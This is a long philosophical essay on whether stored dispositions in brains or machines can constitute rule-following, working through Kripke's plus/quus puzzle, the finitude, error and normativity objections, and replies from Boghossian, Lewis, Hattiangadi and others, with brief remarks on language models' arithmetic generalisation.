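# Whether causal dispositions can account for rule-following, in brains and in machines

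## What following a rule is, and why it is thought to be a stored state

To follow a rule is to act in a certain way because the rule calls for it. People follow rules when they add numbers, castle in chess or put a verb into the past tense, and engineers build machines that give the same answers. Philosophers disagree about what this ability consists in. A common answer is a lasting physical state, in a brain or a circuit, that makes the person or machine respond correctly when a case comes up. The main objection is that such a state determines only what the person or machine will do, while a rule determines what it would be correct to do. The debate goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and most of the current literature responds to Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

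### Conforming and following

Suppose two people each write 2, 4, 6, 8. Ruth is continuing a series by the rule "add 2". Karim has never seen these numerals and is copying their shapes from a printed sheet. If the sheet has 11 next instead of 10, Karim will write 11 and will have copied correctly, but Ruth would be making a mistake if she wrote 11.

A rule, as the term is used here, is a standard that sorts possible actions or answers into correct and incorrect, including in cases nobody has encountered. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), "add 2" makes 12, 14, 16 correct and 13, 19, 20 incorrect for someone who has reached 10. A rule's extension is the set of all cases that accord with it. The extension of addition contains every triple of two numbers and their sum, so it is infinite.

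Conforming to a rule is behaving as the rule requires, whatever the cause. Following a rule is conforming because of the rule, so that the rule guides the action and can serve as the reason for it. Ruth follows "add 2". Karim's marks conform to it, but he follows some other rule, about copying. Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, argues that conformity is not sufficient for following, since any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules and nobody follows them all. (Ruth's four numerals also fit "write the even numbers below 10, then stop".) Conformity is not necessary either. Ruth may misread her last numeral, or lose concentration and write 15, and still be following "add 2" badly, so the definition also has to cover failed attempts.

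Other people can use a rule to judge what someone does even when that person is not following it. In one of Boghossian's examples, Nora is playing roulette, has a hunch that the next number will be 36, and bets all her money on it. We can criticise her belief as irrational because she had no evidence for it, although she was not following any rule.

For Boghossian, the "because" in the definition requires the rule to be the person's own reason for acting, not just a cause of what she does. Suppose a malicious scientist accepts the rule that a woman should answer every email on receipt, and programs her brain so that she does. The rule is part of the causal history of her replies, but she is not following it. A person's reason for acting need not be a good one. A gambler who accepts the fallacy that black is due after a run of reds follows a rule when he bets on black, and the rule makes sense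 of the bet without justifying it. Boghossian allows a thinner notion of rule-following for calculators, in which the addition rule programmed into a calculator explains its answers even though it does not act for reasons.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models that draws on Wittgenstein and Kripke, holds that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. On this view, following a rule requires a place in a shared practice, in which others evaluate and correct what one does and can ask for its justification. This is a much stronger condition than Boghossian's. If it is right, no state inside a single head or machine could be enough for rule-following.

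Both views allow that Ruth can follow the rule without thinking about it at each step. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, compares the practised rule-follower to a cowboy who lets the cattle wander ahead and steps in only when one strays. Someone may take a pepper for a tomato out of habit, but biting into it makes her doubt this, and she then looks properly. As long as she is ready to correct herself in this way, she controls what she does by habit. An air-conditioning system also controls the temperature of a room, and it too can fail. Pettit thinks people differ from it because, at least when they actively follow a rule, they are aware of the target and intend to hit it.

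### Dispositions and the states beneath them

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under a certain condition, as fragile glass tends to break when struck. It has a trigger (the blow), a response (the breaking) and, usually, an underlying physical basis (the way the molecules of the glass hold together). An object can have a disposition that is never triggered, so a glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it.

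The simplest definition of a disposition is the simple conditional analysis, under which an object is disposed to give response *M* in condition *C* if and only if it would give *M* if *C* obtained. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine all endorsed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the counterexamples that have since put it in doubt. In one, a dead electrical wire is connected to a device that senses an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so by the analysis it is live even while it is dead. In another, a fragile glass is wrapped in thick packing. It would not break if struck, so by the analysis it is not fragile.

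In 1997 David Lewis proposed a repair, on which an object has the disposition only if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would join with the trigger to cause the response. The dead wire has no such property, so it no longer counts as live. The packed glass remains a difficulty because its structure stays intact under the blow and it still does not break. Lewis answered by describing the trigger more exactly, as a blow without packing. Other philosophers add "under standard conditions" to the definition. Critics reply that, unless those conditions can be specified independently, the definition means only that the glass would break unless it didn't. Accounts of rules that appeal to "normal conditions" face a similar risk, since we may need the rule itself to identify which conditions are normal.

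Lewis's intrinsic property is close to what is meant by a stored state, which is the lasting physical or computational condition of a brain or machine that underlies its dispositions. In Ruth's case, it is whatever her schooling left in her brain. Her dispositions differ from Karim's even though their pages match. Without the printed sheet, Karim would stop but Ruth would carry on, and only Ruth could say what comes after 30. A large part of the appeal of dispositions is that they can distinguish two people whose behaviour has so far been the same.

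### Three strengths of the claim

The idea that rule-following is a stored state can mean any of the following, in order of strength:

1. People and machines that follow rules have stored states that dispose them to respond as they do.
2. These states explain their behaviour.
3. Having these states is all that following the rule consists in.

The objections concern only the third claim, dispositionalism. A critic can grant that Ruth's brain contains a state she needs in order to continue the series, and that a neuroscientist could predict her next numeral from it. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that Kripke's imagined sceptic allows his opponent to know everything about the opponent's behavioural, mental and physical history. The sceptic asks whether anything in that history amounts to following one rule rather than another.

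Most dispositionalists want a reductive account, one that uses no notion of meaning, intention, correctness or rule. Cheng's *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* lists dispositional theories of mental states, colours, values and goodness as well as of meaning. Dispositions appeal partly because they fit easily into a physical picture of the world. Nobody thinks that a fragile glass contains anything beyond its matter and the way that matter behaves, and if Ruth's grasp of "add 2" is the same sort of thing, it doesn't require anything more either.

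Dispositions also seem to extend to new cases, as rules do. On the commonsense picture that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes, someone who has learned to add has done only a limited number of sums, but the rule she grasped already determines the answer to every other sum. A disposition concerns what would happen in conditions that have not yet arisen, so it can explain why Ruth correctly answers a sum she has never seen, which a record of her past answers cannot.

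Finally, the account applies to brains and machines in the same terms. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, consider a version for language models. Training optimises an objective that assigns probabilities to words, or pieces of words, given types of context. Like a disposition, this objective has consequences for inputs outside the training data. They do not think that it fixes a rule, because nothing in it guarantees that new inputs will follow the patterns of the old ones. In their addition tests, models were nearly perfect on numbers no longer than those in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. A dispositionalist can accept that this is where the models' dispositions stop and conclude that the models had not acquired addition. The result therefore does not by itself decide whether a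 better set of dispositions would have been enough to fix the rule.

### Wittgenstein's worry about the apparatus

Wittgenstein doubted early on that understanding is a state of this kind. In §149 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he writes that anyone who calls knowing the alphabet a state of the mind is thinking of a state of an apparatus, perhaps of the brain, that explains how the knowledge shows itself, and that such a state is called a disposition. He objects that there would then have to be two criteria for the state, one based on how the apparatus is built and the other on its effects. In practice, we decide whether a child knows the alphabet by listening to her recite it, without knowing anything about the structure of her brain.

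Morelli (2018), in *Wittgenstein on dispositions as abilities*, argues that Wittgenstein's criticism here is narrower than many readers suppose. In other writings, Wittgenstein treats knowing and understanding as dispositions, meaning abilities that people acquire by training and keep when their attention is elsewhere. He objects to inferring that a person contains a mechanism that does something from the fact that she can do it. In the *Blue and Brown Books*, he uses the example of the pianola, a mechanical piano in which holes in a paper roll guide the hammers. He says that no such mechanism is at work in the games he describes, though we may find it natural to picture a person who carries out orders or continues a pattern in this way.

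A defender of stored states can fairly reply that fragility also has two criteria. We can break the glass or examine its structure, and nobody concludes that its structure is irrelevant to its being fragile. Having two ways to detect one thing is normal in science. But §149 shows that our ordinary standard for knowing the alphabet is correct performance, so anyone who identifies the knowledge with a brain state must first use that standard to decide which state to look for. This challenges the third claim but not the first two.

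### What an account must deliver

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke's challenge has two parts. The first is to find a fact that makes it true that someone was following one rule and not another. The second is to show how that fact determines which later answers are correct.

- The account must fix the extension of the rule, so that Ruth's "plus" stands for addition and not for a function that matches it only on the sums she has met, such as Kripke's invented "quus".
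- It must leave room for error, so that someone can be disposed to give an answer that is wrong by the very rule she is following.
- It must explain guidance and the "should", that is, how the rule can be her reason for an answer and why that answer is the one she should give.
- It must assume none of this in advance.

The last demand applies only to reductive accounts. Philosophers who think meaning is a basic feature of the world, which nothing simpler explains, openly reject this demand. Almost everyone accepts that the extension must be fixed, but philosophers disagree about the "should".

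### From rules to meaning and thought

This matters well beyond arithmetic, because meaning something by a word is like following a rule. If Ruth means blue by "blue", the word applies correctly to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato, whatever she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the comparison to thought. If she intends to see a play on Wednesday evening, going to the theatre accords with her intention and staying at home to grade exams does not. A belief that the cat is on the mat is true in some situations and false in others. If nothing about a person settles which rule she follows, it seems that nothing settles what she means, intends or believes either.

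Boghossian (1989) argues that the problem cannot be confined to language. Some philosophers think that words get their meaning from thoughts, and others think that thoughts get their content from words, but on either view a doubt about one raises a doubt about the other. He adds that "rule-following" is, strictly, the wrong name for the problem. To follow a rule in the ordinary sense is to try intentionally to do what it requires, and an intention already has content. Thoughts therefore cannot get their content from people following rules, because people must already have thoughts with content to follow a rule.

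Wright (2012) likewise separates two questions. The first is how I can tell which rule I have been following, which arises for rules only because it arises for every kind of content. The second is how I can tell what a rule I already grasp requires of me in a particular case, which concerns rule-following as such. A theory might answer the first without answering the second, for instance if each application of the rule needed an interpretation, and that interpretation needed another.

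Reiland (2024) concludes in *Rule-Following II* that accounts of linguistic meaning and of basic mental representation face different demands. Using a word is normally something a person does intentionally, so an account of linguistic meaning has to explain guidance. The mind's most basic representation of a table cannot be an intentional action, because intentional action already depends on representation. An account of that representation therefore doesn't have to explain guidance, though it still has to fix an extension and leave room for error. Most current dispositional theories are about this basic kind of representation. A dispositional theory could succeed for the perceptual state that registers a table and still fail for Ruth, who writes 10 because the rule is to add 2.

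## A person who answers 68 + 57

Someone asks Ruth for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. Suppose she has never before added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since everyone has done only finitely many sums.) In his 1982 book, Kripke imagines a sceptic who accepts the arithmetic but asks how she can be sure that 125 is the answer that fits what she has always meant by "plus".

### Plus and quus

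The sceptic introduces a function called quus, or quaddition:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, in every other case

All of Ruth's past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic suggests that she may have meant quus by "plus" all along. If so, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as before, and by answering 125 she has changed its meaning without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kripke calling this suggestion "absolutely wild". But it involves no contradiction, so if it is false, some fact about Ruth must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

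Words for ordinary objects raise the same question. Verheggen repeats Kripke's example of "tabair" in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a collection she edited in 2024. The word applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is there. Someone who has never been to the Eiffel Tower has used "table" only in ways that fit both meanings.

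The sceptic grants Ruth complete knowledge of her own history, so he is not suggesting that she has forgotten what she meant. At first he questions only what she meant in the past, because he needs words with a settled meaning to ask his question. But if nothing made "plus" mean addition yesterday, the same is true today.

This problem differs from the old problem of induction, which is whether past observations justify beliefs about unobserved cases. In induction, the unobserved fact exists and we may be wrong about it, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there is a fact. Guardo (2012), in *Kripke's Account of the Rule-Following Considerations*, points to a passage in which Kripke drops the assumption that Ruth has considered only finitely many sums. Even if she had thought of them all, and had told herself to reply "125" if anyone asked for 68 + 57, the sceptic could ask what made those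 words an instruction to say 125 and not something else. Guardo adds that the sceptic can ask this even about a sum she has already done.

Ruth may protest that she never learned a list of sums. She learned a general rule, and with some mathematical training she could state one exactly. Writing *s*(*y*) for the number after *y*, addition obeys two equations:

- *x* + 0 = *x*
- *x* + *s*(*y*) = *s*(*x* + *y*)

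Together they determine every sum, and quus violates the first, since 57 quus 0 is 5. But as Guardo points out, the equations settle how Ruth is to use "+" only if something has already settled how she is to use "*s*", "=" and "0". The sceptic can reinterpret those symbols as easily as he reinterpreted "plus". If she explains them in other words, he can reinterpret the explanation.

Kripke rejects several other candidates for similar reasons. A mental picture or a special feeling that comes with the word "plus" is no better than a written instruction, because Ruth could take it in more than one way. Some philosophers hold that she grasps an abstract meaning, which picks out addition. The sceptic asks what made it true that she grasped that meaning and not one that picks out quus.

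### How far Ruth's dispositions reach

Ruth has a better answer, which is that if someone had asked her yesterday for 68 + 57, she would have said 125. This fact about her as she was yesterday needs no interpretation, and it rules out quus as defined above. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, turns this answer into a theory: a person means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two numerals, she is disposed to reply with the numeral for their sum when asked to add them.

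Kripke raises three objections to theories of this kind. The first, discussed in the next section, is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The second is that dispositions are finite, and the third is that they concern what someone will do rather than what she should do.

The finitude objection moves the point at which quus departs from addition. Let *N* be a number so large that Ruth could not take in *N* or anything larger. Boghossian calls numbers beyond a person's reach "inaccessible". Reading out a number ten billion digits long at one digit a second would take more than three hundred years, so Ruth would die before she had heard the whole question. The new quus agrees with addition when both numbers are below *N* and gives 5 otherwise.

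Ruth's dispositions all fit both functions equally well, because the functions give different answers only from *N* upwards, where she isn't disposed to give any answer. She may shrug, lose track or die. There are infinitely many such functions, one for each choice of *N*, and her dispositions exclude none of them.

She could shorten some huge numbers by writing them as powers of ten. Boghossian replies that she would have to define that notation using words whose meaning is already settled, and that there would still be a largest number she could handle.

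Blackburn (1984) answers in *The Individual Strikes Back* that finite things can have dispositions that cover infinitely many cases. A glass would break if struck at any of infinitely many places, times and angles. It is even disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, Blackburn thinks, Ruth's dispositions extend to sums she will never reach. The answer she would accept is the one she would get by repeating, often enough, the procedures she is disposed to use.

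The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to the word "procedures", because using a procedure is already following a rule, which is what the account is supposed to explain. Boghossian replied in 2015 that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with exactly the structure it has here, and it would break there because of that structure. But to imagine Ruth answering a question about inaccessible numbers, we have to give her a different brain, perhaps one as large as the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not make her a potential world champion. Boghossian also notes that a Volkswagen Golf would overtake a Bentley if it had a Ferrari's engine, yet nobody concludes that the Golf is disposed to overtake the Bentley. We may ask what Ruth would say if she were rested and sober, because that changes her circumstances, but not what she would say if she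 had different powers.

Kripke had already considered this reply, and he thought nobody knows what Ruth would say if she had a bigger brain. She might go mad or start to quadd. If we stipulate that the bigger brain would let her carry out her intention to add, we assume what we set out to explain. Boghossian thinks this is too quick, because our ignorance shows only that we cannot yet assert the dispositional theory, and science might one day discover what Ruth would do with a bigger brain. He thinks the theory still fails, because it has to explain what she means with the brain she has.

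C. B. Martin and John Heil defend dispositions in another way. Ruth may be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers even though her life is too short to work out some sums, just as the glass in the previous section is fragile even though its packing would keep it from breaking when struck. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird reply that the packing is external to the glass, whereas the limits on Ruth's memory and attention are part of her.

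Martin and Heil also suggest that her mastery of addition, which applies to numbers of any size, is a separate state from her capacity to take in numbers, which is limited. Boghossian illustrates this with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. The table alone determines which function the machine computes, however short the tape is.

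The most promising reply to the finitude objection appeals to column-by-column addition, which resembles how people actually add. For each column, Ruth needs to know only what to do with two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which comes to 200 cases, all within her reach. But she must also repeat the step in every column, and her brain will fail to do this at some point. We therefore need a reason to say that it embodies "repeat for every column" and breaks down, rather than "repeat up to a certain column and then stop". The same question arises for a calculator. Boghossian concludes that the problem has only moved from the word "plus" to the part of the brain that houses the rule. A dispositionalist can answer that scientists often distinguish what a mechanism does from what interferes with it. The remaining question is whether they could make that distinction in Ruth's brain without first assuming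 that she is adding.

### Whether addition is the more natural candidate

The replies so far look for more dispositions in Ruth. Henry Jackman thinks she has enough of them and that Kripke misdescribes how they bear on meaning. On Verheggen's summary, Jackman takes Kripke's target to be a theory that ties each word to its own disposition. Jackman would instead consider all of a person's dispositions together and ask which overall interpretation makes best sense of them. In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* (2024), he argues that mistakes then pose little problem, but that finitude does show that the relation between meaning and use is normative in one way. On an approach like this, when two interpretations both fit everything Ruth would do, something else has to make one better than the other.

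David Lewis proposed what that might be in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He starts from Hilary Putnam's argument that countless interpretations of our words would make our theories true. We cannot exclude the unwanted ones by adding a statement about what we mean, because that statement would need interpreting too. Lewis concludes that the missing constraint lies in the things we refer to, some of which are more eligible to be referred to than others because they are more natural. For Lewis, natural properties are the ones that figure in laws and causes. His cat Bruce, for example, has a sharp boundary where the density and chemistry of matter change. A cat-shaped region of assorted matter that always stays a few steps behind Bruce has no such boundary, so a word is much more likely to refer to Bruce.

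For Ruth, this means that all instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. Lewis calls quadding "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an "or". Nothing in Ruth amounts to an intention to do something different when the numbers get big, so she intends the function that goes on in the same way.

Boghossian asks where this notion of naturalness comes from. If "natural" simply means whatever makes "plus" refer to addition, Lewis's appeal to naturalness doesn't explain why "plus" refers to addition. If the notion comes from the study of laws and physical similarity, it is unclear whether it applies to mathematical functions at all, and no experiment shows that addition is more natural than quus.

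Another objection concerns Ruth's knowledge of her own mind. She knows that 125 fits what she meant, and she doesn't infer this from a theory about which functions are natural. We also normally take her word for what she means, although naturalness is an objective matter on which she has no special authority. A defender of Lewis can reply that the facts that settle what she means need not be her evidence for it. Ruth then doesn't need to make an inference, but the reply doesn't explain her authority. Some critics complain that Lewis gives Ruth almost no say in what her own word refers to.

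James Shaw has recently defended a version without Lewis's metaphysics. In his view, Ruth means addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good applications she and others have made of the word. He uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses, which he finds in Wittgenstein. This avoids the question of how physics could rank functions, and it is hard to deny that addition is the more regular of the two. But the view depends on which applications are good, and a reductive account would have to identify those without using the rule. This becomes difficult when someone's mistakes are as regular as her successes. Shaw does not try to answer the normativity objection.

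If Lewis or Shaw is right, there is a fact of the kind the sceptic demands, but strict dispositionalism is still false. Two functions can fit everything Ruth is disposed to do, and a feature of the functions themselves determines which one she means by "plus". Her stored state is therefore only part of what gives the word its meaning.

### "Normative, not descriptive"

The normativity objection would stand even if Ruth's dispositions had no limits. On the dispositional theory, if she means addition by "+", she will answer 125. Kripke protests that what follows is that she *should* answer 125, if she intends to accord with what she meant before. She might be tired, or careless, and not do it. "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive," he writes. The argument goes as follows:

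1. If Ruth means addition by "+", then she should answer 125 when someone asks her for 68 + 57.
2. So whatever her meaning addition consists in must be a fact from which it follows that she should answer 125.
3. From a fact about her dispositions, it follows only that she will or would give some answer.
4. Therefore her meaning addition does not consist in a fact about her dispositions.

The argument depends on what "should" means. In his 1989 survey, Boghossian took the normativity of meaning to be a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. If "she should answer 125" means only that 125 is the correct answer, almost everyone accepts premise 1. But premise 3 then amounts to the claim that dispositions cannot determine which answers are correct, which is what the finitude and error objections were meant to establish. The argument is an independent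 objection only if "should" means that Ruth is under some kind of obligation.

Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss, and Boghossian (in a 2005 paper) all deny that meaning creates an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* illustrate their reasoning with chairs. We can sort objects into chairs and non-chairs, but nothing follows about what anyone ought to do until we add a norm, such as an instruction to carry the chairs outside. In the same way, the meaning of "+" sorts answers to "68 + 57" into one correct answer and many incorrect ones. If Ruth ought to tell the truth, she ought to give the correct answer, but that obligation comes from the norm of truthfulness. If she says "5" as a joke, her answer is false but she has done nothing wrong. Kripke's own formulation also relies on something besides meaning, since he says what Ruth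 should do *if* she intends to keep to her earlier meaning.

Daniel Whiting defends the obligation. He holds that a word's meaning permits speakers to apply it correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, but that other considerations can override both. This accommodates the joke, because a reason to amuse people can outweigh a reason to use "+" correctly, just as an emergency can outweigh a promise. Alexander Miller replies that correctness is always correctness in a particular language. It is then a platitude about English that "125" is correct in English arithmetic, with no direct consequences for what anyone ought to do. Whiting can explain why misuse seems to be a fault, but he still has to show that the fault lies in the misuse itself and not in saying something false or confusing one's listeners.

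Verheggen takes the middle position that meaning has only hypothetical consequences for action but has them essentially. The fact that a mushroom is poisonous gives people a reason not to eat it if they want to live, but the mushroom could have the same chemistry in a world where nobody wanted anything. A word's meaning, however, must imply how to use the word if one wants to speak truly. This would make facts about meaning unlike other natural facts without giving Ruth any unconditional duties. The *Notes* reply to arguments of this type that meaning may have its practical consequences essentially only because having correctness conditions is part of having a meaning. Any two things related in that way would have practical consequences of the same kind, so the normativity would not be special to meaning.

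Even if Whiting or Verheggen is right, the argument may still fail. Boghossian (2015) compares it with an argument against utilitarianism. The concept of goodness may differ from the concept of producing the most happiness, but a utilitarian can still hold that both concepts pick out the same property. Likewise, the concept of meaning could be normative while the property it picks out is a disposition.

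Guardo, in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, restates the objection without appealing to obligations. He starts from the idea that following a rule is acting *on* it. Whatever sets the standard for a speaker's use of a word must therefore be able to motivate that use, and only something she knows about without inference can motivate her. She has no such knowledge of dispositions she has never exercised, so they cannot set the standard. This version depends on the requirement of guidance, which a later section discusses. It would count against a dispositional theory of what Ruth means by "+", but not obviously against a dispositional theory of the basic perceptual states that, Reiland argues, nobody uses intentionally.

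Boghossian prefers a different replacement, which he calls the argument from explanation. Suppose Ruth is disposed to say "125" but keeps quiet. She has that disposition partly because she means addition by "+". If meaning addition were just this disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself, which nothing can do. A defender of stored states can accept this argument and identify what Ruth means with the condition that underlies her dispositions, as the molecular structure of a glass underlies its fragility. But the defender must then say what makes that condition a state of meaning addition and not quus, which brings back the finitude objection.

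If the anti-normativists are right, one objection to dispositionalism fails, but the others remain. A dispositional account must still explain why 125 is correct and 5 is not, and its explanation must cover numbers of every size and people who make mistakes. Hattiangadi has argued that Kripke's challenge looks less formidable if theories of meaning don't have to generate obligations. But she and Boghossian, who both reject the claim that meaning is normative, draw a conclusion from cases like Ruth's that goes well beyond the failure of dispositionalism.

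### Do the physical facts settle what Ruth means?

A physicalist can give up on defining "meaning addition" in terms of dispositions. Scott Soames objects that Kripke shows at most that we cannot *deduce* what Ruth means from facts about her behaviour and brain. The physical facts might still determine what she means, just as being H<sub>2</sub>O makes something water although nobody could work this out from the concept of water. The weakest claim of this sort is that meaning supervenes on the physical, so that two people cannot differ in what they mean unless they differ physically.

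Boghossian (2015) argues that the finitude objection defeats even this claim if meaning is determinate. Ruth's dispositions do not distinguish addition from a quus function that differs from it only at inaccessible numbers, so some other natural fact would have to distinguish them. He rejects several candidates. Her dispositions to check and correct her answers stop at the same numbers as her dispositions to answer. Appealing to facts about her brain raises the question of which rule it embodies. Her causal history might help explain why "dog" refers to dogs, but numbers do not cause anything. Deferring to experts does not help, because they are finite too. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured one way of treating numbers that no human could ever take in. He also rejects Lewis's naturalness, for the reasons given above.

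Boghossian has a further argument. Suppose that Ruth's dispositions, over the numbers she can handle, are enough to make her mean addition. Now imagine someone with the same limits who means the late-diverging quus and uses the word correctly. His dispositions would match hers exactly, so by hypothesis he would mean addition. To mean quus, he would have to get quus wrong on the sums he can do, which is absurd. No human being could then mean quus by a basic, undefined word, and Boghossian asks what could make addition so special. Lewis's answer is that addition is the more natural function, so the argument adds little against someone who accepts natural functions.

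Paul Horwich responds that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that perhaps dispositions like Ruth's determine addition without anything explaining why. Boghossian agrees that explanations end, but thinks we can still recognise an implausible claim. He borrows an example from Stephen Schiffer in which a photographer says "Stand over there!" and a philosopher insists that these words picked out a region with a perfectly exact boundary, though nobody knows where it runs. Nothing about the photographer seems capable of fixing that boundary. Boghossian thinks that, in the same way, nothing about Ruth seems capable of determining addition.

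Hattiangadi's *Quadders and Zombies* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers minimal physical duplicates of ourselves, creatures who match us in every physical respect and have nothing added. Quadders are duplicates who mean quaddition by "plus". Zombies, as she uses the term, are duplicates whose words and thoughts are not about anything. If either is possible, the physical facts do not guarantee that Ruth means addition. The argument is modelled partly on Kripke's earlier case against identifying the mind with the body. Its weak point is the claim that quadders are possible and not merely describable. A follower of Lewis would say that a duplicate of Ruth must mean addition too, since addition is as eligible for the duplicate as for her.

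The conclusion is less extreme than that of Kripke's sceptic, who infers that nobody has ever meant anything by any word. Kripke found that result intolerable and tried to avoid it by appealing to the agreement of a community. Boghossian and Hattiangadi allow that there may be a fact about what Ruth means, provided that it is something over and above the physical facts. But then two people could match in every cell and every word they will ever say, even though only one of them means addition, and no test could reveal the difference. It is also hard to see how such a fact could help explain why Ruth's hand writes 125, when the physical facts would be the same without it. This is especially awkward for Boghossian, whose argument from explanation assumes that meaning explains use. Kripke dismissed the suggestion that meaning is a primitive state as desperate, because it leaves the nature of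 that state completely mysterious.

Boghossian's argument also leaves physicalists the option of accepting that what Ruth means is indeterminate. This would make no difference in daily life, since addition and a late-diverging quus differ only on sums that nobody will ever do. But it would be a problem for mathematics. Everyone believes that the sum of two even numbers is always even, which is true of addition but false of quus, because quus gives 5 for any pair of even numbers from *N* upwards. If it is indeterminate which function "sum" stands for, then it is also indeterminate whether the theorem is true.

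## A person who always forgets to carry

Unlike Ruth, whose difficulty was with sums too large for anyone to do, Owen gets small sums wrong. He writes 28 for 19 + 19 and 52 for 27 + 35. He adds the digits in each column correctly but never carries the 1. He does this whether he is rested or tired, and checking doesn't help because he checks his work in the same way.

Most of us would say that Owen is adding, but badly. A dispositionalist has to explain what makes that true, because Owen's answers perfectly fit a different function.

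### The function Owen's answers fit

Carry-free addition, written ⊕ here, works as follows. Write one number above the other. In every column except the leftmost, write only the last digit of the column's total. In the leftmost column, write the whole total. The result is the ordinary sum minus the carries that go missing:

- *x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* − *L*
- *L* is the value of the lost carries: 10 if the two digits in the units column total ten or more, 100 if those in the tens column do, and so on, ignoring the leftmost column

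So 19 ⊕ 19 = 38 − 10 = 28, and 27 ⊕ 35 = 62 − 10 = 52. For Kripke's sum, 68 ⊕ 57 = 125 − 10 = 115. When the person drops no carry, as in 23 + 45, the function agrees with addition.

According to the simple dispositional theory, Owen means by "+" whichever function his answers fit. On this theory, he means carry-free addition and 28 is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a speaker like Owen to show why this is unacceptable, because we want to be able to say that 28 is wrong by the standard of what he means. This is the error objection, which holds that people can be disposed to make mistakes, so what they would do cannot define what is correct.

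Boghossian pointed out in 1989 that the simple theory gives the word the wrong extension here and also makes error impossible by definition, since whatever someone is disposed to say counts as correct. A theory could allow for error and still give the wrong extension. If Owen meant whatever function fits his answers on Mondays, he could make mistakes on Tuesdays, but 28 would still be correct.

Writing 28 isn't always a mistake, however. Petra plays a number puzzle whose rules define "+" as addition without carrying. She too writes 28 for 19 + 19, and she is right. If Owen is wrong, something other than their answers to sums must distinguish him from Petra.

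The naturalness of addition does not seem to account for that difference. Unlike quus, carry-free addition has no special clause that takes effect at an arbitrary number. It is the method schools teach, minus one step, and Owen's mistakes are as regular as his correct answers. A follower of Lewis could object that carry-free addition is still less natural than addition, because its results depend on our writing numbers in base ten. But Petra means carry-free addition anyway, so we cannot use naturalness to determine which of the two functions Owen means.

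### Where the rule gets back in

The usual repair is to count only some of a person's dispositions. The theory needs such a filter even for people who can carry. In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane imagines Gertrude, who sometimes gives an answer that is one too high, rolls her eyes at simple arithmetic, and sneezes whenever she hears "57". Nobody thinks her sneezes help determine what she means by "+". The difficulty, according to Lane, is that a filter that is too loose would count the sneezes, while one that is strict enough may work only because it mentions the rule.

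Boghossian says a reductive filter would have to be a property that a disposition has if and only if it is a disposition to use the word correctly, and the theorist must describe that property without mentioning meaning or any other content. Agreement with other speakers is one candidate, but speakers can share a mistake. On a dark night I may take a cow for a horse, and, as Boghossian says, 17,000 people just like me would do the same. If agreement made us right, "horse" would mean *horse or cow*. Fred Dretske proposed the conditions under which someone first learned the word, but these don't help with Owen if he has been forgetting to carry since his first lesson.

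Other filters reintroduce the rule, sometimes without the theorist noticing, most obviously in the description of the response. A dispositionalist may say that Ruth is disposed to "give the sum". The word "sum" is acceptable here, because a theorist can use her own arithmetic to describe a pattern in Ruth's answers, just as an astronomer can describe an orbit as an ellipse without supposing that the planet knows geometry. However, Kripke's formulation of the theory has Ruth reply with a numeral that *denotes* the sum, and denoting is a kind of meaning. To be strict, the theorist should describe only shapes and sounds, such as the marks "125" following the marks "68 + 57".

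Talk of procedures is riskier, because saying that Owen is using the carrying procedure but leaving out a step already assumes that he differs from Petra. The step is missing only by comparison with a method he is supposed to be following, not from his pencil movements themselves.

Lane believes that even describing dispositions in terms of shapes and sounds assumes too much. A disposition to respond to "+" requires that the same sign can occur again, and Lane holds that what counts as the same sign depends on a rule. Wittgenstein asks how someone continuing the series 2, 2, 2 knows that the next figure has to be "2". Lane's argument seems weaker than the others, because a scanner can group marks by shape before anyone has settled what they mean. If no physical likeness counted until a rule had picked it out, we could not even say that two glasses share the disposition to break. Lane's point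 is stronger for signs that have little in common except their use, such as a printed "+" and the spoken word "plus".

The definition of good conditions can also presuppose the rule. Suppose we count only what Owen would write in conditions in which he makes no mistakes. A mistake is an answer that conflicts with what he means, so we need to know what he means before we can identify the conditions. We can specify physical conditions, such as silence, sleep, coffee and sharp pencils, without deciding which function he means, but he will still write 28. Guardo (2021) remarks of a similar proposal, in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, that a long life and a lifelong supply of paper would help with long sums but not with an incorrigible tendency to make mistakes.

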